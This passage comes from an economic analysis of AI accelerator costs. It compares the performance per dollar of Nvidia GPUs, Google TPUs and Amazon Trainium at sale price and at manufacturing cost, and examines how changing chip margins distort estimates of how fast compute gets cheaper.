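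Marvell (2026) put its gross margin at 52.8%, or 58.4% after adjustments, for the quarter it reported in December 2026. It expects an adjusted margin of 59% to 60% in the following quarter. MarketBeat's *What Marvell Technology (MRVL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* reports that Marvell expects the same range throughout fiscal 2028. Most of Marvell's products are not custom accelerators, so these figures are weak evidence of what it earns on Trainium.

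### Performance per dollar at the price each owner pays

Epoch AI has compared the performance per dollar of accelerators sold in late 2025. It measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number, to account for differences in precision between chips. The H100 at its 2025 price scores 1.

| Accelerator | Score, fourth quarter of 2025 | Price used |
|---|---|---|
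| H100 | 1.00 | $26,000, sale price |
| GB200 | 1.76 | about $37,000, sale price |
| GB300 | 2.33 | about $43,000, sale price |
| Trainium2 | 4.38 | about $4,000, cost to Amazon |
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | about $4,100, cost to Google |

The GB200 is the version of the B200 that Nvidia sells in racks, with a peak speed about 10% higher.

On these figures, a dollar spent on TPU v6e chips buys more than three times as much rated speed as a dollar spent on GB200s. This fairly describes what each owner gets for its money, but it is a poor guide to which chip is cheaper to make, because the Nvidia prices include the designer's margin and the Google and Amazon prices do not. Epoch AI warns that this makes TPUs and Trainium look better than they would to an outside buyer.

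### The same comparison at cost

If the unit cost of a GB200 is about 20% of its sale price, its score at unit cost is:

1.76 / 0.20 = 8.8

Nvidia's figure is well above the TPU's 5.88 and twice Trainium2's 4.38. It is about 10 if we use Epoch AI's estimate of $6,400 to manufacture a B200 instead of the 20% share. On this basis, Nvidia's accelerators look cheap to build for their rated speed, and customers seem to pay more for them only because of Nvidia's margin.

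But the $4,100 that Google pays for a v6e includes Broadcom's margin, part of which pays for layout and engineering work. Nvidia's own engineers do that work, and unit cost excludes their salaries. A fairer comparison removes Broadcom's margin as well. At a build cost of $1,750, the v6e scores:

5.88 × $4,100 / $1,750 ≈ 13.8

| Accelerator | At the owner's price | At the designer's cost | With the design partner's margin also removed |
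|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| GB300 | 2.3 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Trainium2 | 4.4 | 4.4 | above 4.4 |
| TPU v6e | 5.9 | 5.9 | 13.8 |

The v6e now scores higher than both Nvidia chips. Its lead over the GB200 holds across Epoch AI's likely cost ranges, which give scores of about 9.0 to 11.5 based on the B200's cost and 12.7 to 15.1 for the v6e. Its lead over the GB300 is less certain, and the GB300 is also a newer chip.

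Nvidia appears to spend less than Amazon on manufacturing per unit of rated speed. For Trainium2 to match the GB200's figure of 8.8, Marvell and Alchip would need margins of about 50% on everything Amazon pays for the chip, which seems unlikely given reports that Amazon leaves them thin margins.

### Why rated speed can mislead

All of these scores use the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet. Accelerators rarely reach their peak, and some designs fall further short than others, depending on the model, the software and how fast data arrives from memory and other chips. If, hypothetically, a v6e achieved 40% of its peak on some task and a GB200 achieved 60%, the v6e's score at build cost would fall to about 9.2 relative to the GB200's 8.8, and its lead would almost disappear.

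Differences in memory also complicate the comparison. Memory is usually the most expensive part of an accelerator, so a chip with little of it has a high rated speed per dollar. Google designed the v6e as a low-cost chip and makes other TPUs with much more memory for training large models. One of these, the older v5p, costs Broadcom about 50% more to build than the v6e.

Trainium2 compares better with Nvidia's B200 on memory per dollar than on rated speed per dollar. A B200 costs about 1.6 times as much as a Trainium2 and has about twice the memory, so it provides about 1.25 times as much memory per dollar, but about twice as much rated speed per dollar. As with the H20, memory matters most for generating text, so Trainium2 may be closer to Nvidia's other chips on that work than its score suggests.

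The scores also leave out servers and networks. Reaching the same total speed takes more accelerators if each one is slower, and each needs a place in a server and a connection to the others. The v6e has about 0.93 times the H100's rated speed and the GB200 about 2.5 times. If every accelerator needed a hypothetical $10,000 of surrounding equipment, a given amount of rated speed would cost 1.2 times as much with GB200s as with v6e chips, compared with 3.3 times when only the accelerators count. The real ratio is probably higher than 1.2, because a smaller chip needs less power, cooling and network capacity.

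Software also affects an accelerator's useful speed. Google and Amazon write much of the software for their own accelerators and can design a chip around the models they expect to run. An outside customer has neither advantage and may have to switch from CUDA, so the same TPU can be better value for Google than for another buyer.

### An earlier attempt to value TPUs

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates what Google spent on training its models. Google had never sold a TPU at the time, so the researchers calculated the chips' value in two ways.

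Their low estimate was a manufacturing cost. They started with the estimated cost of building a cluster of H100s, scaled it by the TPU's speed relative to the H100, and adjusted for the chip's age. They then divided by 1.64, their ratio of a server's price to the price of its accelerators, to get the cost of the TPU alone. This gave $2,203 for the TPU v4. They considered it too low because it did not account for research and development, Google's smaller production volumes of TPUs, or the expense of working with Broadcom.

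The high estimate is what a GPU of equal performance would have sold for when the TPU came out. Interpolating between the prices of Nvidia chips gives $12,119 for the v4, five and a half times the manufacturing cost. That price includes Nvidia's margin, which Google does not pay on a TPU.

Cottier and colleagues used the geometric mean, the square root of the two values multiplied together:

√($2,203 × $12,119) ≈ $5,170

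Epoch AI later estimated that Google paid $3,400 for a v4. That falls between the two older values, but if it is right, the compromise was about 50% too high. The manufacturing estimate was also high, since Epoch AI now puts the v4's build cost at $1,100 to $1,500.

The method used to value TPUs also affects comparisons of AI training costs. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware and energy for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million, compared with $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini Ultra would probably have looked more expensive than GPT-4 if they had valued every TPU at the price of an equivalent GPU. Their estimate of the cost of buying TPU hardware was also less certain, with a range of 0.2 to 4 times the central estimate, compared with 0.5 to 2 times for GPUs.

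### How many chips repay the cost of a design

A company that designs its own accelerator pays for the design once and then saves money on each chip it uses. It breaks even when the savings equal the design cost:

break-even number of chips = design cost / saving per chip

The saving depends on what the same computing would cost from Nvidia. At the late-2025 scores, the rated speed of one v6e would cost about $13,700 in GB200s:

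$4,100 × 5.88 / 1.76 ≈ $13,700

Google therefore saves about $9,600 on each v6e. Matching a Trainium2's rated speed with GB200s would cost about $9,960, and by the same calculation Amazon saves about $5,960 on each Trainium2.

The design cost is harder to find because neither company reports it separately, but two published amounts give a sense of its scale. Meta disclosed spending about $987 million on chips and design work from Broadcom in 2024. Nvidia spent $18.5 billion in fiscal 2026 on research and development for all its chips, networking and software. Designing one competitive accelerator probably costs a company an amount between these two. The table uses both, with the lower one rounded to $1 billion, and adds an arbitrary middle value.

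| Design cost | TPU v6e chips to break even | Trainium2 chips to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 104,000 | 168,000 |
| $5 billion | 520,000 | 840,000 |
| $18.5 billion | 1.9 million | 3.1 million |

Google has almost certainly passed the break-even point. Epoch AI's spending estimates imply that Google bought about 2.4 million v6e chips by the end of 2025 and saved about $23 billion in total, more than Nvidia's research budget for fiscal 2026.

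It is less certain whether Amazon has recovered its design costs. It had installed about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. At a saving of $5,960 per chip, it would have saved about $8.3 billion, enough to cover a design cost of $5 billion but not $18.5 billion.

Both results assume that a unit of rated speed is worth as much on an in-house chip as on an Nvidia one. If it were worth only half as much, the saving on a v6e would fall to about $2,700, and Google would still save more than $6 billion. The saving on a Trainium2 would fall to less than $1,000. Amazon would need about a million chips to recover even a $1 billion design cost, and its total saving would be around $1.4 billion.

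Large buyers can also negotiate discounts from Nvidia, which reduce the saving from an in-house chip. But having its own chip may help a company win those discounts, and the calculation doesn't include that benefit.

A smaller company would rarely save money by designing its own accelerator. At Google's saving per chip, a buyer of 10,000 accelerators would save at most about $96 million, far less than a competitive design is likely to cost. The chips that the design partners help create therefore come mainly from the few companies that use hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

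### Outside sales and newer in-house chips

For years, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them from Google's cloud business. Google and Broadcom have begun selling the chips directly, including to the AI developer Anthropic. Contract prices are private, but the late-2025 scores suggest that Google could charge about $13,700 for a v6e before a buyer got less rated speed per dollar than from a GB200. Its gross margin at that price would be 70%. Against the GB300, the limit would be about $10,300 and the margin 60%. Most buyers would want a lower price to compensate for adapting their software.

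Outside sales also change what it costs Google to use a TPU. When Google has more buyers than chips, keeping a chip means giving up a sale. Using a v6e that it could sell for $10,000 then costs Google $10,000 in lost revenue, even though it paid Broadcom only $4,100 for the chip.

Several other companies have their own accelerators, at very different stages:

- **Meta** said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips. Most were probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Broadcom planned to begin volume deliveries of a newer MTIA accelerator in the quarter to November 2026, according to AktienCheck.
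- **OpenAI** also works with Broadcom. Tan told investors in September 2026 that Broadcom had delivered the first chip.
- **Microsoft** has deployed some of its Maia chips but has published little about how many.

Financial Express' *UBS stays bullish on Broadcom's AI story* reports that Broadcom has agreements to supply more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity to AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, through 2028. Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to double to about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and to double again the year after. These forecasts include networking chips, and Broadcom has an interest in making them optimistic.

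Competition among the design partners could make in-house chips even cheaper. Marvell and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek are expanding their work with large cloud companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *AVGO Stock Dips 4% After-Hours*. If their lower prices forced Broadcom to cut its margin on a v7 from 58% to 45%, Google would pay about $9,200 for the chip instead of $12,000.

### Have in-house chips lowered Nvidia's prices?

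There is little public evidence that in-house chips have lowered Nvidia's prices. Epoch AI estimates that the average price of an H100 fell from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, and SemiAnalysis reported a price cut in 2024. But the shortage of H100s was easing by then and Blackwell was about to replace them, so Nvidia had reason to cut the price even without competition from TPUs.

Nvidia has since charged more for each new accelerator. Its margin is about to fall, but Broadcom's is falling too. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Broadcom (Q4 Preview)* attributes the pressure on profits across AI chips to memory prices. If in-house chips were forcing Nvidia to charge less, its margin should fall by more than memory costs explain, but its accounts show no clear sign of a larger fall.

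Nvidia may have responded in ways that list prices do not reflect, such as by giving private discounts to the cloud companies that design their own chips or by offering more speed for the money. The GB300 provides about 32% more rated speed per dollar than the GB200, which Nvidia launched less than a year earlier. However, Nvidia improved its chips between generations long before TPUs were for sale, so this gain may not be a response to competition from them.

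While accelerators are scarce, Nvidia can also sell its chips to someone else if it loses an order to Google, so competition puts less pressure on its prices.

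## How far price data misstate the fall in compute cost

Most estimates of how fast computing gets cheaper are based on prices. Margins at Nvidia and its suppliers changed a good deal between 2023 and 2026, so prices are an unreliable guide to manufacturing costs over those years. Whether prices overstate or understate the fall in cost depends on which margin is used to correct them.

### Epoch AI's price series

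Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of accelerators sold rose by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%) from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. These figures use constant 2025 dollars. Without the inflation adjustment, growth was 45% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49% as the current figure in November 2026.

For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined speed of all the chips sold by the money spent on them:

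performance per dollar = Σ (speed × units) / Σ (price × units)

Each chip therefore counts in proportion to the spending on it. Nvidia's chips dominate the result because they made up about 80% of spending in the last quarter of 2025.

Because of this weighting, the average can move even when no chip has become better or worse value. On a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, the average fell from about 0.92 to 0.87 between the first and third quarters of 2023. The H100's own score rose slightly, but H100s were displacing chips with higher scores, including Google's TPUs. The H20, Nvidia's slowed-down chip for China, had a similar effect in early 2025, when it scored 0.32 and accounted for about a tenth of spending. Without it, the average would have been 1.75 instead of 1.60, so the end of H20 sales raised the average by about 9% without any improvement in technology.

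Performance per dollar also grew unevenly, rising only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as Blackwell chips replaced Hopper ones. A single growth rate therefore describes it poorly. The average rose about 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, which is 40% a year. Epoch AI gets 49% by fitting a trend line to all 12 quarters, and the low values in the first half make the line steeper. The confidence interval reflects how much the quarters scatter around that line but does not cover errors in the prices.

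Epoch AI's chip prices are rough. It uses one price per chip, except for the H100 and H200, whose price it lowers each year, so the data omit later discounts and surcharges on other chips. Even the H100's price is uncertain. Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's revenue implies an average closer to $30,000.

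For TPUs, Epoch AI estimates the build cost and adds an assumed margin for Broadcom, so the resulting price cannot show changes in Broadcom's actual margin.

Speed here again means each chip's rated peak, which can differ a lot from actual results. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of running a DeepSeek large language model on different Nvidia systems. The GB200's peak speed is about 10% higher than the B200's, but peak speed per dollar would not have predicted the gaps in their running costs. At the setting that served the most users at once, a million tokens cost $0.043 on the GB200 and $0.061 on the B200. At a setting with fewer users and faster responses, a million tokens cost $0.136 on the GB200 and $0.083 on the B200.

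Epoch AI keeps a second price series, which divides the launch price of an eight-GPU server by eight. The server price includes processors, ordinary memory and other parts that probably have lower margins, so a change in the accelerator's margin would affect this series less.

### The correction for a changing margin

The performance that a dollar of manufacturing cost pays for is the performance per dollar of price multiplied by the price-to-cost ratio. Over time, the growth factors multiply in the same way:

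growth in performance per dollar of cost = growth in performance per dollar of price × growth in the price-to-cost ratio

Suppose price data show growth of 49% in one year. The table gives the growth at cost for three hypothetical changes in gross margin.

| Gross margin over the year | Growth factor of the price-to-cost ratio | Growth in performance per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Widens from 70% to 75% | 1.20 | 79% |
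| Stays at 75% | 1.00 | 49% |
| Narrows from 75% to 70% | 0.83 | 24% |

Price data understate the fall in compute cost when margins widen, overstate it when margins narrow, and give the correct rate of change when margins hold steady.

The error is largest over short periods. If the margin took five years to widen from 70% to 75%, the corrected growth rate would be 55% a year instead of 79%. Epoch AI's series covers only three years, so even a modest change in margin matters.

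### Correcting with Nvidia's company-wide margin

The easiest margin to use is the one in Nvidia's accounts. It was 64.6% in the quarter to April 2023, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*, and Nvidia reported 75.0% for the quarter to January 2026. The price-to-cost ratio therefore rose from 2.82 to 4.00, or by 42% over two and three quarter years. That is about 13% a year:

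1.49 × 1.135 ≈ 1.69

On this calculation, performance per dollar of cost grew by 69% a year, and prices understated the fall in cost. The same calculation using Nvidia's adjusted margins, which rose less, from 66.8% to 75.2%, gives growth of 66% a year.

This correction is probably too large, because it multiplies a fitted trend by a change between two end points. When both are calculated from end points, performance per dollar of price grew by 40% a year and performance per dollar of cost grew by 59%.

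The choice of end points also matters because nearly all of the widening happened in 2023. Nvidia's margin for all of fiscal 2024 was 72.7%, so it must have averaged about 73.8% in the three quarters after April 2023. The margin was 75.0% in fiscal 2025 and 71.1% in fiscal 2026. A trend line through these averages shows almost no growth in the price-to-cost ratio, or growth of nearly 4% a year if the $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s is excluded. With these trends, the corrected growth rate is between 49% and 54%.

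About a fifth of the spending in Epoch AI's series also goes on chips from other companies, and Nvidia's margin says nothing about those.

### Correcting with the cost of individual chips

The alternative is to compare two accelerators directly. Raymond James put the cost of making an H100 at $3,320, or 11% of Epoch AI's 2023 price for the chip. Epoch AI estimated that a B200 costs $6,400 to make, or 18% of a $35,000 sale price.

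| | H100 in 2023 | B200 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (H100 = 1) | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Sale price | $30,000 | $35,000 | 1.17 |
| Unit cost | $3,320 | $6,400 | 1.93 |
| Price-to-cost ratio | 9.0 | 5.5 | 0.61 |
| Speed per dollar of price (H100 = 1) | 1 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Speed per dollar of cost (H100 = 1) | 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

For the B200, sale prices greatly overstated the fall in the manufacturing cost of compute. Its rated speed per dollar was almost twice the earlier chip's at sale prices, but only 19% higher at manufacturing cost. If the two chips are about two years apart, speed per dollar grew by 40% a year at sale prices and 9% a year at manufacturing cost.

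This result fits the B200's design, which has two logic dies, each only about 15% faster than the H100's single die. Nvidia increased the speed mainly by putting more silicon in the package, which raised the manufacturing cost, and it raised the price by a much smaller percentage than the cost rose.

In dollars, however, Nvidia's gross profit per chip rose from $26,680 on the H100 to $28,600 on the B200. A single B200 is slightly faster than two H100s, which together sold for $53,360 above manufacturing cost in 2023, so gross profit per unit of speed fell. That fall accounts for most of the improvement in performance per dollar.

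The numbers are uncertain, especially the H100's cost. SemiAnalysis put the H100's gross margin above 85%, so its cost was less than 15% of its price. For the B200, Epoch AI's likely costs and the reported prices give a range from 14% ($5,700 of $40,000) to 24% ($7,300 of $30,000). The cost share could therefore have stayed about the same if the H100 was at the high end of its range and the B200 at the low end, but it rises in most other combinations.

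A lower H100 price would also reduce the gap. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the H100s in an eight-GPU server cost about $24,000 each, though Epoch AI found no confirmation that buyers could get them separately at that price. At $24,000, speed per dollar of price would have grown by 58% between the two chips instead of 97%, which is still three times the growth per dollar of unit cost.

### Why the two corrections disagree

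Nvidia's company-wide margin rose between early 2023 and early 2026, while the margin on its leading accelerator seems to have fallen. Both can be true because the company's product mix changed.

In fiscal 2023, data-centre products brought in $15.0 billion of Nvidia's $27.0 billion revenue, or 56%. By the quarter to January 2026, they brought in $62.3 billion of $68.1 billion, or 91%, according to Nvidia (2026). Suppose that data-centre products had a gross margin of 77% throughout and everything else had one of 50%. The company-wide margin would have been:

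fiscal 2023: 0.56 × 77% + 0.44 × 50% ≈ 65%

quarter to January 2026: 0.91 × 77% + 0.09 × 50% ≈ 75%

The shift away from gaming chips could thus explain the whole increase, even if no product's margin changed. These two margins are hypothetical, and write-downs of unsold stock also affected the reported figures, but the example shows that the company-wide margin is a poor guide to the margin on accelerators.

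The H100's price in 2023 supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI lists it at $30,000 all year, while Nvidia's margin rose from 64.6% in one quarter to an average of 73.8% over the next three. If the H100's margin had risen by the same amount at that constant price, its unit cost would have fallen by about 26% within months. Nvidia did report cheaper components late that year, but such a large fall in one chip's cost is hard to believe.

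Epoch AI's series uses the prices of individual accelerators, so the margin on individual accelerators is the right one for converting it to cost. The company-wide margin is better for working out how much of Nvidia's total revenue goes on making its products. It has the advantage of coming from accounts published every quarter, whereas the chip-level comparison relies on two outside estimates made years apart by different analysts.

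An AI developer estimating how much computing its budget will buy needs neither correction, because it pays the sale price. The corrections matter for projecting how cheaply the industry could build accelerators, or for judging how much of a past price trend could continue.

Unit cost can mislead such a forecaster too, because it includes the suppliers' margins. Memory makers were losing money on memory in 2023 and earning large profits by late 2025. If Nvidia's suppliers averaged a 40% margin on the parts of an H100, its resource cost was about $2,000, compared with roughly $2,850 for a B200. Speed per dollar of resource cost would then have grown by about 60% between the two chips, three times as much as speed per dollar of unit cost. The 40% is a guess, but any rise in suppliers' margins would make Nvidia's costs understate the improvement in manufacturing.

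### The fall in Nvidia's margin in late 2026

Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia forecasts a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the quarter to January 2027. At the midpoint, the price-to-cost ratio would be 3.51, down 12% from 4.00 a year earlier.

Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, so the growth of performance per dollar in 2026 is not yet known. If it were 49% again, the correction would be:

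1.49 × 3.51 / 4.00 ≈ 1.31

Performance per dollar of cost would have grown by only 31%, or by 28% to 33% across the forecast range. The product mix is a smaller problem here than in 2023, because data-centre products dominate Nvidia's revenue at both dates. The switch to Rubin racks, which contain more expensive parts, still makes the comparison imperfect.

The lower margin comes largely from more expensive memory, and memory costs more mostly because memory makers' margins have risen. If Nvidia delivers a rack at a price agreed before memory prices rose, the customer pays the same as before, so price data show no change. Nvidia's unit cost rises by about 13%, judging by the forecast margin, but the labour, materials and equipment needed to build the rack hardly change. Using Nvidia's margin to correct the price would therefore suggest that accelerators had become harder to make, when the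 main change was that memory makers were keeping more of the money.

If Nvidia's margin then settles at the 72% to 73% the company expects for fiscal 2028, prices and unit costs will again change in proportion. The bias will then disappear from that year's growth rate, even though the margin will be lower than in 2025.

### The effect on learning rates

A learning rate estimated from prices has the same bias. Suppose that the price of a chip falls by 10% while cumulative output doubles, and that the gross margin rises from 60% to 70%. For a chip that first sold for $100, the cost was $40. It now sells for $90 and costs 30% of that, or $27:

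$27 / $40 = 0.675

The cost has fallen by 32.5%, more than three times as much as the price. A forecaster who used the price would report a learning rate of 10%.

A fall in margin is worse for a forecaster. If the margin instead fell from 70% to 60%, the cost of making the chip would have risen 20%, from $30 to $36, but the price would still be 10% lower and would look like evidence of learning.

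Price data are less misleading when they cover many doublings of output. If the margin widened from 60% to 70% over ten doublings instead of one, a price-based learning rate of 20% would correspond to a cost-based rate of about 22%. Price data can therefore give a reasonable learning rate for industries such as solar power, which have had many doublings, but the boom in AI accelerators has been too short for that.

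According to Epoch AI, the computing power of accelerators sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If cumulative output grows at the same rate, it doubles about 1.3 times a year. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, the price of a unit of performance falls by a third each year, or by 26% per doubling of cumulative output. The table applies the same method to the corrected growth rates and shows how wide the range is.

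| Basis for the growth rate | Annual growth in performance per dollar | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sale prices | 49% | 26% |
| Unit cost, company-wide margin at two end points | 69% | 33% |
| Unit cost, trend in the company-wide margin | 49–54% | 26–28% |
| Unit cost, H100 compared with B200 | 9% | 6% |

These figures are illustrations, not usable forecasts. Sales grew about six-fold in 2023, so cumulative output doubled more often early in the period, and the true learning rates are probably lower. But the differences between the rows greatly affect projected costs. After five more doublings of output, a unit of performance would cost 78% less at a learning rate of 26%, 86% less at 33%, and only 27% less at 6%.

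### Margins and prices of earlier chips

Memory in the 1990s went through a complete cycle of this kind. The table shows average annual changes for DRAM, based on Micron's accounts.

| Annual change | 1990–1995 | 1995–2001 | 2001–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per transistor | −14% | −53% | −17% |
| Cost per transistor | −25% | −45% | −25% |
| Price-to-cost ratio | +15% | −15% | +11% |

Cost here includes research and other operating expenses, so the ratio is lower than a ratio based on gross margin. Measured by prices alone, progress became almost four times as fast after 1995, then slowed sharply after 2001. Costs also fell faster between 1995 and 2001, but their rate of decline changed much less. The rest of the change in the rate of price decline came from a glut that reduced Micron's margin and a recovery that restored it.

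Intel's processors followed a milder version of the same pattern. Their quality-adjusted price fell by 63% a year from 1994 to 2001 and by about 40% a year from 2001 to 2004. Much of the slowdown came from the recovery in Intel's margin rather than slower technical progress. Intel's manufacturing cost per transistor on its leading high-volume processors fell by a fairly steady 35% a year from 1995 to 2005, and chipmakers kept introducing new processes about every two years.

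Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, studied the earlier, faster decline using data on Intel's separate lines of business. She found that Intel's markup on microprocessors shrank substantially during the 1990s. Quality-adjusted prices therefore fell faster than costs, but only a little, because most of the price decline came from better chips.

For both memory and processors, costs kept falling throughout, but margins distorted how fast they appeared to fall over periods of three to seven years. This is some reason to trust long-run trends in AI chips, but much less reason to trust any trend measured over the three years since 2023.

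A price index can also mismeasure prices themselves. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2015), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, investigated why the official US producer price index for microprocessors fell by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013, when the chips were still improving quickly. The index tracks the price of the same model from one period to the next, which worked while Intel cut the price of old models whenever it launched better ones. Within a year of launch, Intel had cut the price of every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001, but of only about 10% of those it introduced in 2012.

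Once Intel began holding its list prices steady, a buyer could get a faster new chip for the price of an old one, but the official index recorded no change because neither model's price had moved. Byrne and colleagues instead used a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on performance and then tracks the price of a given level of performance. Their index, based on newly launched models, fell by 43% a year from 2008 to 2013. A later version of the work, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), also found faster declines than the official index showed from 2004 to 2009, but slower ones before 2004.

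An official index of that kind would be even more misleading for AI chips. Epoch AI's price for the H100 fell by about 7% a year from 2023 to 2025, while the price per unit of rated performance fell by about a third a year because buyers moved to newer chips. Epoch AI's method avoids this error by including each new chip as it goes on sale.

Byrne and colleagues' results also suggest that rated speed can be a misleading measure of quality. When they measured quality by technical specifications such as clock speed, the price decline slowed sharply after 2004, much like the official index, but it stayed rapid when they used test scores for typical computing tasks. Intel had stopped raising clock speeds because its chips were overheating, and was improving performance in other ways. For AI accelerators, relying on rated speed could overstate or understate the price decline, since a chip's useful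 speed may improve less or more than its rated peak.

Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, approaches the question from the cost of manufacturing. He breaks down the cost of a transistor as follows:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of working silicon × area per transistor

Each new manufacturing process used to halve the area per transistor, while the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly. If that processing cost were constant, the cost of a transistor would fall by 21% a year with a new process every three years, and by 29% a year with one every two years, the pace from the mid-1990s.

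Both conditions later weakened. According to Intel's figures, the area per transistor shrank by only 38% with each new process between the early 2000s and 2012, or about 21% a year on a two-year cycle. Processing costs also rose, partly because the industry never made an expected move to larger wafers. Intel's two-year cycle ended in 2014. Flamm finds that price declines slowed for memory, for chips made by foundries and for Intel's processors. Byrne and colleagues' index suggests otherwise for Intel, and Flamm discusses why Intel's prices might behave differently from those of other chips.

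The slowdown in transistor cost declines makes it less likely that cheaper transistors explain most of the recent gains in AI chips. The price per unit of rated performance fell by 33% a year in Epoch AI's series, while Flamm estimates that transistor costs fell by an average of 20% to 30% a year under Moore's law before the slowdown. Logic dies also make up only about 14% of the B200's unit cost. Better chip designs and lower gross profit per unit of performance must account for much of the difference.

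### What rental prices add

Cloud companies rent out accelerators by the hour, and rents can respond to a shortage or a glut within days. Purchase prices often come from contracts signed months before delivery, and Epoch AI's series holds most of them fixed. Rents are therefore better evidence of how scarce computing is at a given moment. A rising rent for an old chip is a strong sign of scarcity, because the chip has not improved and the cost of building it has already been paid.

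Rents are worse evidence of production costs than purchase prices are. They cover electricity, buildings, staff and the operator's profit as well as the accelerator, whose purchase price already includes Nvidia's margin. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running an H100 costs a large cloud company $1.17 an hour. At a hypothetical rent of $1.80, the operator's margin is 35%. If a shortage pushed the rent up by a third, to $2.40, the margin would rise to 51%, even though the chip cost no more to make or run.

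Newer chips also improve the economics of a data centre by less than their purchase prices suggest when all ownership costs are counted. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning a GB300 at $2.31 an hour, about twice that of an H100. The GB300 has nearly four times the rated speed, so each dollar of ownership cost buys about 1.95 times as much peak computing. At Epoch AI's purchase prices, each dollar buys 2.33 times as much.

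## How much more compute the same money would buy without the margins

If accelerators sold for what they cost to build, a fixed budget would buy more of them. How many more depends on which margins disappear and what share of the budget goes on accelerators. This section assumes that manufacturers could supply every extra chip at the lower price, which they could not have done in 2026, and that buyers would spend the whole saving on more compute.

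### Nvidia's products alone

Customers paid Nvidia $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026 for goods that cost it $29.2 billion. If Nvidia had sold at cost, the same money would have bought 4.0 times as many products. Selling at cost would leave nothing to pay Nvidia's engineers, so the table also shows two prices that cover the company's $9.2 billion of operating expenses.

| What the price covers | Revenue needed for the quarter's products | Products for the same money |
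|---|---|---|
| Cost of goods | $29.2 billion | 4.0 times as many |
| Cost of goods and operating expenses | $38.4 billion | 3.0 times |
| Both, plus an operating margin of 20% | $48.0 billion | 2.4 times |

The lower two rows assume that operating expenses grow in proportion to output. They would probably grow more slowly, because designing a chip costs about the same whether Nvidia ships one million or three million. If expenses stayed at $9.2 billion, the same money would buy 3.7 times as many products with no operating profit and 2.9 times as many with a 20% operating margin.

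The gain also shrinks as Nvidia's margin falls. Nvidia expects a margin of 71.5% for the following quarter. If it priced its products at their cost of goods, customers could then buy 3.5 times as many for the same money.

Some customers may already have part of this gain. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, estimate that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its whole Nvidia fleet before installing any Google TPUs. They see Nvidia's investments in AI developers as a substitute for price cuts. If OpenAI in effect pays $70 for hardware that lists at $100 and costs Nvidia $25, the same money would buy 2.8 times as much hardware at cost, rather than the 4.0 times implied by the list price.

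### A whole data centre

Accelerators also need buildings, power equipment, cooling and other firms' hardware, none of which gets cheaper when Nvidia's margin falls. If Nvidia's products account for a share *s* of the cost of a site and carry a gross margin *m*, removing the margin gives:

gain = 1 / (1 − *s* × *m*)

A widely used estimate of *s* comes from a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people debate AI forecasts. In the comments on his own post, Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, put Nvidia's content at $22 billion in a one-gigawatt site that costs about $50 billion. Without a 75% margin, that content would cost $5.5 billion and the site $33.5 billion:

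$50 billion / $33.5 billion ≈ 1.5

Nesov takes the $22 billion from SemiAnalysis's post on TPUs and calls it "Nvidia GPU content", part of $34 billion of computing equipment. The $22 billion may leave out some of what Nvidia sells. Patel and colleagues point out that Nvidia also earns its margin on the processors, switches, network cards and cables around the accelerators. If some of the other $12 billion of equipment is also Nvidia's, the gain is larger than 1.5.

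The broker Bernstein arrived at a share similar to Nesov's in late 2025, though its total for the whole site was lower, at $35 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that GPUs made up 39% of Bernstein's estimated capital cost and processors 3%. At a 70% margin, Nvidia's gross profit came to about 29% of the total, so without it the same money would buy 1.4 times as much compute.

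Bernstein also estimated that if the margin on accelerators fell only to 50%, the same capital would pay for nearly 19% more racks. The formula gives the same answer. A GPU that costs $30 to make would sell for $60 instead of $100, so GPU spending would fall from 39% of the old total to 23.4%, and the site would cost 15.6% less.

### Cost breakdowns from 2026

More recent figures suggest that Nvidia's share is larger. According to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, put the cost of a gigawatt of Rubin systems at up to $47 billion, with about 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. The racks would cost $32.4 billion, or 69% of the total. Some of that money goes to rack builders and makers of power and cooling parts. If Nvidia received between 85% and 100% of the rack cost, removing a 75% margin would let the same money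 buy 1.8 to 2.1 times as much compute.

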